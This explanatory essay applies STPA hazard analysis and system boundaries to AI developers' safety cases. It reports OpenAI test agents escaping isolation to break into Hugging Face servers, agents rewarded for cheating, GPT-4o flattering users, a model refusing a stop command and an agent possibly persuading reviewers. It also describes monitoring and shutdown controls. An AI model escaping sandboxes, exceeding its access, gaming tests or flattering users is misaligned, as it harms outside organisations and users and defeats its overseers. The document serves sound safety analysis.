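Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the level. Regulators would have to weigh possible deaths against benefits such as scientific discoveries, whose value may not show up in a company's revenue. They would also need developers' help with the calculation. Developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold intelligence about attackers and vulnerable targets, so neither is well placed to estimate all four inputs alone.

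## Can the system be defined as the developer's own service and organisation?

A developer knows its own service in detail, though it may not know how many people will misuse its model. It chooses the filters, employs the staff who answer alerts, and decides who may switch the model off. If it defines the system as everything it runs, the model becomes a component of a defined system again, and engineers can analyse that system's hazards.

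Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) say in *From Silos to Systems* that the system boundary should enclose the parts that designers, engineers or automated agents can control to some degree. A developer can change its own monitoring, for example, but not how carefully a pharmacist reads the model's output.

With this boundary, the developer can supply much of what AMLAS requires. It can describe the service's design, including the other protections, and the model's role in the service. It can also derive safety requirements for the whole service from a hazard analysis. But it has only a partial picture of the environment, because the users are outside the boundary.

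### A method that includes the staff

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed with John Thomas, is a hazard analysis method suited to systems made of software, people and procedures. Older methods, some of which date from the 1940s, mostly trace how the failure of one part leads to the failure of the next. Leveson argued that accidents also happen when every part works as its designers intended. Suppose a monitor sends an alert at midnight and the staff read it at nine in the morning, as their instructions say. A model could do damage for those nine hours even though no part of the system had failed.

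STPA therefore treats safety as a matter of control. Somebody or something has to keep the system out of hazardous states, and the analyst looks for ways in which that control could be inadequate. The method has four steps:

1. Identify the losses that the people concerned want to avoid, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system.
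3. Find the unsafe control actions, meaning commands that would cause a hazard in some circumstances, or whose absence would.
4. Work out the loss scenarios, which explain why those unsafe actions might happen.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied these steps to an imaginary AI company. He took the scenario from a sketch of a safety case by Korbak and colleagues. The company lets an AI agent write code and run experiments for its researchers, but doesn't know whether it can trust the agent. The system is the company, including the agent, its users, the monitoring software and the people who check suspicious work. The internet is outside the boundary, although the agent can reach it with restrictions.

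### From lost code to a late shutdown

Mylius lists six losses and follows one, the unauthorised loss of intellectual property. One hazard that could lead to this loss is the agent sending sensitive data to someone outside the company. He inverts this hazard to get the safety constraint that the agent must not send sensitive data to anyone outside the company.

This simple inversion gives the analyst a system-level requirement that can be traced to a loss. The analyst can't rely on the agent alone to meet it, just as SMIRK's neural network couldn't stop the car by itself. The analyst therefore has to find out which other parts of the company help enforce it.

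In an STPA control structure, each controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, gives commands to something else and receives feedback about it. In Mylius's example, the team that maintains the monitoring can shut the agent down. The controller also has a process model, which is its understanding of the thing it controls. If the team wrongly believes that the agent has stopped sending data, it may leave the agent running even though the shutdown command works.

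In the third step, the analyst asks the same four questions about every command. They work like HAZOP guidewords. For the shutdown command, Mylius gives these answers:

| Question | Unsafe version of the shutdown | What the company could lose |
|---|---|---|
| What if nobody gives the command? | The agent keeps running while data leaves the company | Confidential code |
| What if somebody gives it wrongly? | The team shuts down an agent that has sent nothing | Research time |
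| What if it comes at the wrong time? | The team waits before shutting the agent down | Confidential code |
| What if it lasts for the wrong time? | The agent stays off after the team has dealt with the problem | Research time |

The analysis contains at least 24 control actions, so an analyst has at least 96 such questions to answer. Answering them takes time, but it makes people less likely to overlook a shutdown that happens too late while they are thinking about one that doesn't happen at all.

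The fourth step is to work out why a team that had detected an attempt to send out code might delay its response. In Mylius's scenario, managers want to finish an important research task. The team convinces itself that it can let the agent continue under closer monitoring, and the security staff lack the authority to overrule the research leaders. The agent then sends out the code.

Some evidence suggests that commercial pressure can have this effect. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report republished in DT Next, describes two employees who warned that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the company could release the models on time.

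### Turning the scenario into a requirement

Mylius says developers should use loss scenarios to write safety requirements, but he doesn't write any for the late shutdown. An engineer might propose that the security officer on duty must be able to stop the agent without anyone else's approval, and must stop it within 15 minutes of an alert unless the alert proves false.

Both are testable, and a reader could trace both to the loss of code. But STPA is qualitative and doesn't produce the 15-minute figure. The company would have to calculate that from how quickly the harm could happen.

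Suppose the confidential code takes up 20 gigabytes, and the network limits the agent's uploads to 2 megabytes a second. Sending everything would take nearly three hours. A shutdown 15 minutes after the alert would limit the loss to 9% of the code, plus whatever was sent before the alert. That loss might be tolerable if the code is useful only as a whole. But if one page explains a valuable discovery, 15 minutes is far too long, and the company has to prevent the transmission instead of relying on a shutdown.

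The same reasoning can produce requirements for a public service. Suppose an update to the model raises the rate of tenfold dosing errors to 1 in 100, and customers receive a million answers a year about doses. The service then gives about 27 answers with these errors a day. Customers receive about 27 of them if the developer withdraws the update after one day, and about 820 if it takes 30 days.

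In the unchecked triage service, where half the patients take the dose and one in ten of those is seriously injured, the difference is between one or two injuries and about 41. Even if the developer doesn't know the triage service exists, it can justify a requirement to withdraw a faulty update within a day, because faster withdrawal reduces the harm in every product where a wrong dose is dangerous. How many wrong doses are acceptable before the update still depends on the product.

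### How good is the evidence for STPA?

Mylius found causes of failure that Korbak and colleagues hadn't spelled out, some of which combine technical and human weaknesses. For example, the agent might persuade a human reviewer to approve harmful work if it has a way to communicate with the reviewer and the reviewer can be persuaded. Testing the software alone would miss the reviewer's weakness.

This demonstration is useful, but the comparison isn't fair, since Korbak and colleagues never meant their sketch to be exhaustive. Mylius acknowledged that other systematic methods might find the same causes. He was more critical of current practice, finding that developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but described no systematic method for finding hazards.

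Mylius's own analysis doesn't solve the problem of an incomplete list of threats. It starts from 18 hazards that he assumes a threat model has already identified. STPA can help the analyst find many ways for those hazards to arise, but it may never find a hazard missing from the list. All six losses in his example also belong to the company. They include lost productivity and damage to its reputation, but not injuries to the public, so a developer could meet every requirement derived from them and protect only itself. Mylius notes that a full analysis could consider other people's losses, such as harm to national security.

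The evidence on how much work this takes comes mainly from a pilot study at Google, which Mylius cites. Two engineers worked part-time for five months and found several defects. Catching them at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for little work, but the study concerned the reliability of Google's services, not the safety of an AI model. The claim about the four incidents is also a judgement made with hindsight, and one of the two people who wrote the study had helped write the STPA handbook.

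Mylius calls for a trial on a real AI system, using information from its developer. He suggests that one or two people analyse a single threat model, record how long it takes, and compare their results with the hazards the developer already knows about. The comparison would show whether the extra work finds anything important. Until someone runs such a trial on a released general-purpose model, the case for STPA rests on its record in other industries and on examples like his.

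Rismani and colleagues had access to real projects, but two of the three had a narrow purpose. One was a statistical model that warns doctors in the Netherlands of possible sepsis in premature babies, and the other was a system being developed in Canada to choose insulin doses for people with diabetes. The third case, text-to-image services that artists use to plan videos, was closer to a general-purpose model, but the researchers didn't focus on any one service.

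Rismani and colleagues found that the steps of STPA worked in all three cases but needed adapting. Developers can't always see why a model produces an output, and an image generator has a much larger range of possible outputs than a sepsis warning system. People also disagree about which outputs are harmful, a problem that doesn't arise with aircraft crashes. The researchers turned their adaptations into a guideline called PHASE. They report that PHASE helps analysts find hazards that build up from several small problems, include social causes of harm, and identify who could prevent each harm. It also supports monitoring for new hazards after release.

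These findings come largely from the researchers' reflections on their own analyses. They show that people can apply STPA to AI products, but not that it prevents more harm than another method. The analyses also depended on access to people. The lead researcher met two specialists every month for eight months to analyse the insulin system, and she interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15 for the image generators. An outsider with only a published system card would struggle to draw an accurate control structure.

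A common objection to STPA is the time it takes. Mylius replies that a developer can start with the losses it fears most and reuse much of the analysis for later products. If each claim in a safety case corresponds to a hazard, an unsafe action or a scenario, staff can also see which claims to check when part of the service changes. He suggests that language models could do some of the work, because the method divides it into small tasks. But he cites researchers who consider AI-written safety arguments experimental until someone shows they are valid.

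### A training run as the system

A developer can draw the boundary even more tightly, around a single training run. A run has no customers, the developer chooses the computers, tasks, tools and network connections, and only a few people can stop it. In these respects, a training run is much more like a car than a public chat service is.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases. OpenAI calls this goal an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unprecedented complexity.

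The guidelines cover how the developer trains the model to behave as intended, confines it, and monitors the run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should correct training tasks that reward cheating, test whether the model can escape its isolated environment, keep records that nobody can alter, and have monitors that catch nearly all misaligned actions. The monitoring guideline becomes a testable requirement once the developer attaches a number to it, such as detecting 99 in 100 staged violations.

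Several of the proposals would deal with the causes of delay in Mylius's scenario. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article, describes how the approval would work. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case prepares a dissenting report on the case's possible flaws, and the team has to respond. Each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

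The automatic pause is the strongest of these measures against delay because the model stops if nobody acts. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule from August, staff had to decide to pause, so the model would keep running if a tired or overruled employee let the time limit pass. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) explains that the rule covered training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Even with an automatic pause, an employee could acknowledge the alert and then do nothing about it, so the developer would need a second requirement on what happens after the acknowledgement.

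By November, OpenAI could also carry out a stop order much faster. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a central control can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds, without relying on each research team to build its own off switch. If the August limits still applied, people could take up to an hour to raise an alert and decide what to do, about 100 times as long as the shutdown itself.

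OpenAI changes how much it relies on each protection as a model moves towards release. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how the model will behave, it relies more on isolation and monitoring. Once employees or customers use the model, the model has to be less isolated to allow wider access, and OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the service. This is a form of allocation, so a safety case for training can't simply be reused for release. The September guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage.

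The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He distrusts lists of known problems and wants the board and technical staff to have vetoes too. He also wants developers to count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. An attempt that is stopped today might succeed tomorrow, which is also why safety engineers investigate near misses.

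OpenAI has since suggested a similar duty for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company proposes that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability threshold. For the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people can monitor the model. In STPA terms, this would protect the feedback that every shutdown decision depends on. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the thresholds.

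### What stays outside the boundary

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses both the feedback and the commands that make up the control structure. The decision to publish is still inside the boundary, so the developer can set requirements for who approves it and what evidence they need. But those people must decide correctly, because no command can correct a mistake after the release.

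Integrators are partly inside the system, because a developer can require them by contract to report accidents and can cut off those who don't. Mylius suggests that an analysis could also include regulators and the companies that supply computing power, since they too can act in an emergency. Widening the boundary helps people see who could prevent a harm, but it doesn't give the developer authority over a hospital's staff.

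This boundary also leaves open which of the model's outputs are hazardous. STPA defines a hazard by what would happen under the worst conditions outside the system. For a tenfold dosing error, the worst case might be a nurse on a ward for premature babies who follows the answer without checking it. Every such error would then count as a hazard, even one in a novel, and the developer would again have to write requirements for the strictest context.

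The analysis is least useful when the service works properly and the answer is correct. If the model tells a poisoner how much of a drug is dangerous, the developer's records may look the same as if a worried parent had asked, so staff may receive no alert and have no reason to shut anything down.

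## Which harms are left without a requirement?

A harm can also escape a developer's notice because users like it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, in a way that made it flatter people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could affect people's mental health and lead them to rely on the model emotionally or take risks. It withdrew the update within days.

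### An update that passed its tests

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had its own experts try the model and offered it to a small number of users. The test results generally looked good, and the users liked the model. Some of the experts said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

The OpenAI safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company also checked how its models answered questions about suicide and health, but no release test measured flattery. Its researchers' work on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of the release process.

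One likely cause of the flattery was that OpenAI had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial with users relied partly on the same ratings, so it was poorly suited to detecting the problem.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, discouraged flattery. But without a release test for flattery, this rule wasn't yet a safety requirement.

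The Preparedness Framework didn't cover flattery. OpenAI had published a new version on 15 April, ten days before it finished releasing the update. The framework applies only to updates that might plausibly reach a capability threshold, and flattery isn't a capability that OpenAI tracks. The closest category was persuasion, which OpenAI had just removed.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. A requirement to withdraw a faulty update within a day would have sped up the withdrawal, but only if someone had decided beforehand that flattery was a fault.

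OpenAI then promised to test for flattery. It also said that problems such as deception and hallucination, in which a model states false things as fact, could block a release even if nobody could measure them precisely. It still had no tests for emotional reliance when it launched GPT-5 in August, as it noted in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). When it tested the August model in October, it found acceptable 51% of the answers about emotional reliance and 27% of the answers to people showing signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. An updated model scored 98% and 93%. OpenAI had chosen difficult cases, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

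OpenAI made the new tests part of its standard safety checks for future models, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be about 750,000 of the 500 million weekly users it had reported in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. OpenAI has since tested how well its models handle risks that emerge over several conversations, and reported a 39% improvement in safe responses on suicide and self-harm for GPT-5.5 Instant.

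These tests are an improvement, but OpenAI published the October scores without a pass mark. Calculating one from a tolerable level of harm would be hard, because nobody knows how often a bad answer harms someone who is emotionally attached to the model. Even the clinicians who judged the answers agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

### Tests that reached real companies

In 2026, developers' own safety tests caused harm. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and tried to isolate the agents from the internet instead.

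The agents got online anyway. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour independently. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

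The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI explains that they were trying to pass the test. Many had found the right answer days earlier but believed the grading program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the extra effort gained them nothing.

OpenAI had anticipated part of this danger in its framework. In explaining the High cyber threshold, it warned that a model able to act by itself for long periods might bypass isolated test environments and monitoring, which OpenAI relies on to control all other risks. OpenAI had already classed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as High. The other model, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

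But the framework's requirements didn't clearly apply to the test. Below the Critical level, OpenAI needs safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself only before large-scale use inside the company, and a safety test doesn't clearly count as large-scale use. OpenAI still treated the incident as a matter for the framework afterwards. When it disclosed its role on 21 July, it said its Safety Advisory Group would review the incident.

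OpenAI's engineers had a more specific requirement. They designed the test environment to prevent unauthorised network activity and to let staff see what the models did on the network. OpenAI says it balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. The controls weren't strong enough for models that could find flaws unknown to the software's makers.

OpenAI also had safeguards in its public services that, it concluded, would have flagged the activity as unsafe. But it acknowledged in August that it hadn't monitored models' reasoning in every test and training run with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that the escaped model was never monitored. That is too strong if monitoring includes security monitoring, which raised several alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging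 Face breach* (2026) describes the problem as a failure to notice and act on warnings.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool detected suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents taking ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
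| 5 July | Staff investigated an outage and found that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI shut down the service and cancelled the agents' credentials, but resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security alert revealed unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected them to the Hugging Face break-in the next day |

The decision on 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, is the kind of late shutdown that STPA is designed to find. The staff knew about the message board, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage didn't understand its significance. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule for pausing work might have led to a different decision.

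OpenAI could also derive a requirement from the tasks in the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. These unsolved tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible. It could require every test to let an agent give up safely and to stop after a fixed amount of effort. A tester could check both conditions by including a task with no solution.

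Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. A simpler requirement might prevent such accidents. Before a test begins, someone other than the person who set it up would confirm that the agents can't reach outside systems.

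The cyber threat models described earlier mostly concern people who misuse a model after its release. They wouldn't have led to these requirements, because no criminal was involved and the developer was the one using the model.

### Errors in somebody else's product

A company that builds a legal or medical service on a general-purpose model has to deal with the model's false statements. The model's developer may already measure how often it makes them. In OpenAI's test of about 4,000 short factual questions, GPT-5's hallucination rate rose from 49% in the August version to 52% in the October version, an update that made the model much safer for people in distress.

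Five months earlier, OpenAI had promised to treat hallucination as a possible reason to block a release. But it published no limit with these results, so a reader can't tell whether 52% was acceptable or whether OpenAI thought the other improvements outweighed it. A law firm would still have to set its own limit and test the model on its own work.

The voice-control experiment by Feakins and colleagues shows how responsibility can be divided when a product fails. It was a test, so nobody was in danger. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused the instruction to stop, while the other three models and a simple keyword program used for comparison all selected the stop command.

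The requirement to stop belongs to the integrator, because only the integrator knows that the words are an instruction to a car. The integrator could meet it by choosing another model or by letting the keyword program handle "stop". But only the developer could correct the training that probably led the model to refuse. If the integrator has no duty to report such failures, the developer might never learn of this one, and the next integrator could have the same problem.

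The experiment also shows why an integrator has to define a correct response. When the driver said "Please speed up", all four models chose to move the car into the left lane. The researchers counted this as a match because the keyword program did the same. Changing lanes might be a sensible way to overtake, or it might cause a crash. Feakins and colleagues caution that their scores, which ranged from 17 to 21 matches in 30, measure agreement with the program, not whether the command was right.

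### Does a harm have to be catastrophic?

Feakins and colleagues ask how large a known fault, such as giving a model the wrong goal, must be to count as a hazard under a definition that covers only catastrophes. They give flattery as an example of what this definition leaves out, since flattery could amplify bias or cause psychological harm. Safety engineers increasingly include some psychological harm in their analyses.

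Two failures at OpenAI support the argument for controlling wrong goals before they could cause a catastrophe, because both involved training that rewarded the wrong behavior. In 2025, OpenAI rewarded a model partly for pleasing users, and the model began to flatter them. In 2026, the company found that training had rewarded some agents for cheating on their tasks, which may have made them more likely to look for answers in places they weren't allowed to access. The later models could do far more damage because they had greater abilities and access to tools. If a wrong goal counts as a hazard only once it could cause a catastrophe, developers have no duty to control it while it is still fairly harmless and easier to study.

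Defenders of a high severity threshold reply that the worst harms should come first. OpenAI says it defined severe harm narrowly so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms. This is a reasonable way to divide limited time and money, since preventing an engineered pandemic deserves more effort than preventing chatbot flattery. Fortune (2025) reported that the framework divided AI safety and security experts when it appeared, though some welcomed its clearer risk categories.

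But putting catastrophes first doesn't justify having no requirement for smaller harms. Feakins and colleagues point out that if engineers multiply probability by severity, even a negligible chance of human extinction appears to create an infinite risk. Every other harm would then rank below it, however easy it was to prevent. The British test avoids this by requiring a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. By that standard, OpenAI should have had a test for flattery in April 2025. It was adding one by 2 May, within days of withdrawing the update, so the cost can hardly have been prohibitive.

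Another defence is that existing laws and regulators cover the smaller harms. OpenAI makes a related argument that many risks from persuasion need solutions from society as a whole. For example, it supports state laws on tracing the origin of AI-generated content.

This defence works best for the car. A manufacturer already has to show that its vehicles stop safely, whichever model it uses. It works less well for the break-in at Hugging Face, because laws against computer intrusion don't specify how a developer should isolate a test or when to stop it. It is weakest for the flattery. A company has to run trials before it can sell a new psychiatric drug, but OpenAI could change how a chat service talked to hundreds of millions of people without outside approval. OpenAI didn't announce the change prominently, because it expected the effect to be subtle.

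Lowering the threshold would help only partly. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets a lower one, 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but the harm must come from a single incident. A model that harms people one conversation at a time may never cause an incident that large. The break-in at Hugging Face was more like a single incident, but the harm OpenAI describes is the theft of credentials, code and a limited amount of data.

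OpenAI had identified the danger but hadn't clearly extended the necessary safeguards to its own tests. That gap, more than the size of the harm, explains why the Preparedness Framework failed to prevent the break-in. The failure fits Feakins and colleagues' complaint that safety cases concentrate on release.

Somebody still has to decide which harms belong on the list. Dobbe asks who decides this in the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts, and objects to describing harm from foreseeable malfunctions as "unintended". Flattery was a foreseeable malfunction, because OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time before the update. OpenAI alone decided that flattery would not block a release, and later decided that it could.
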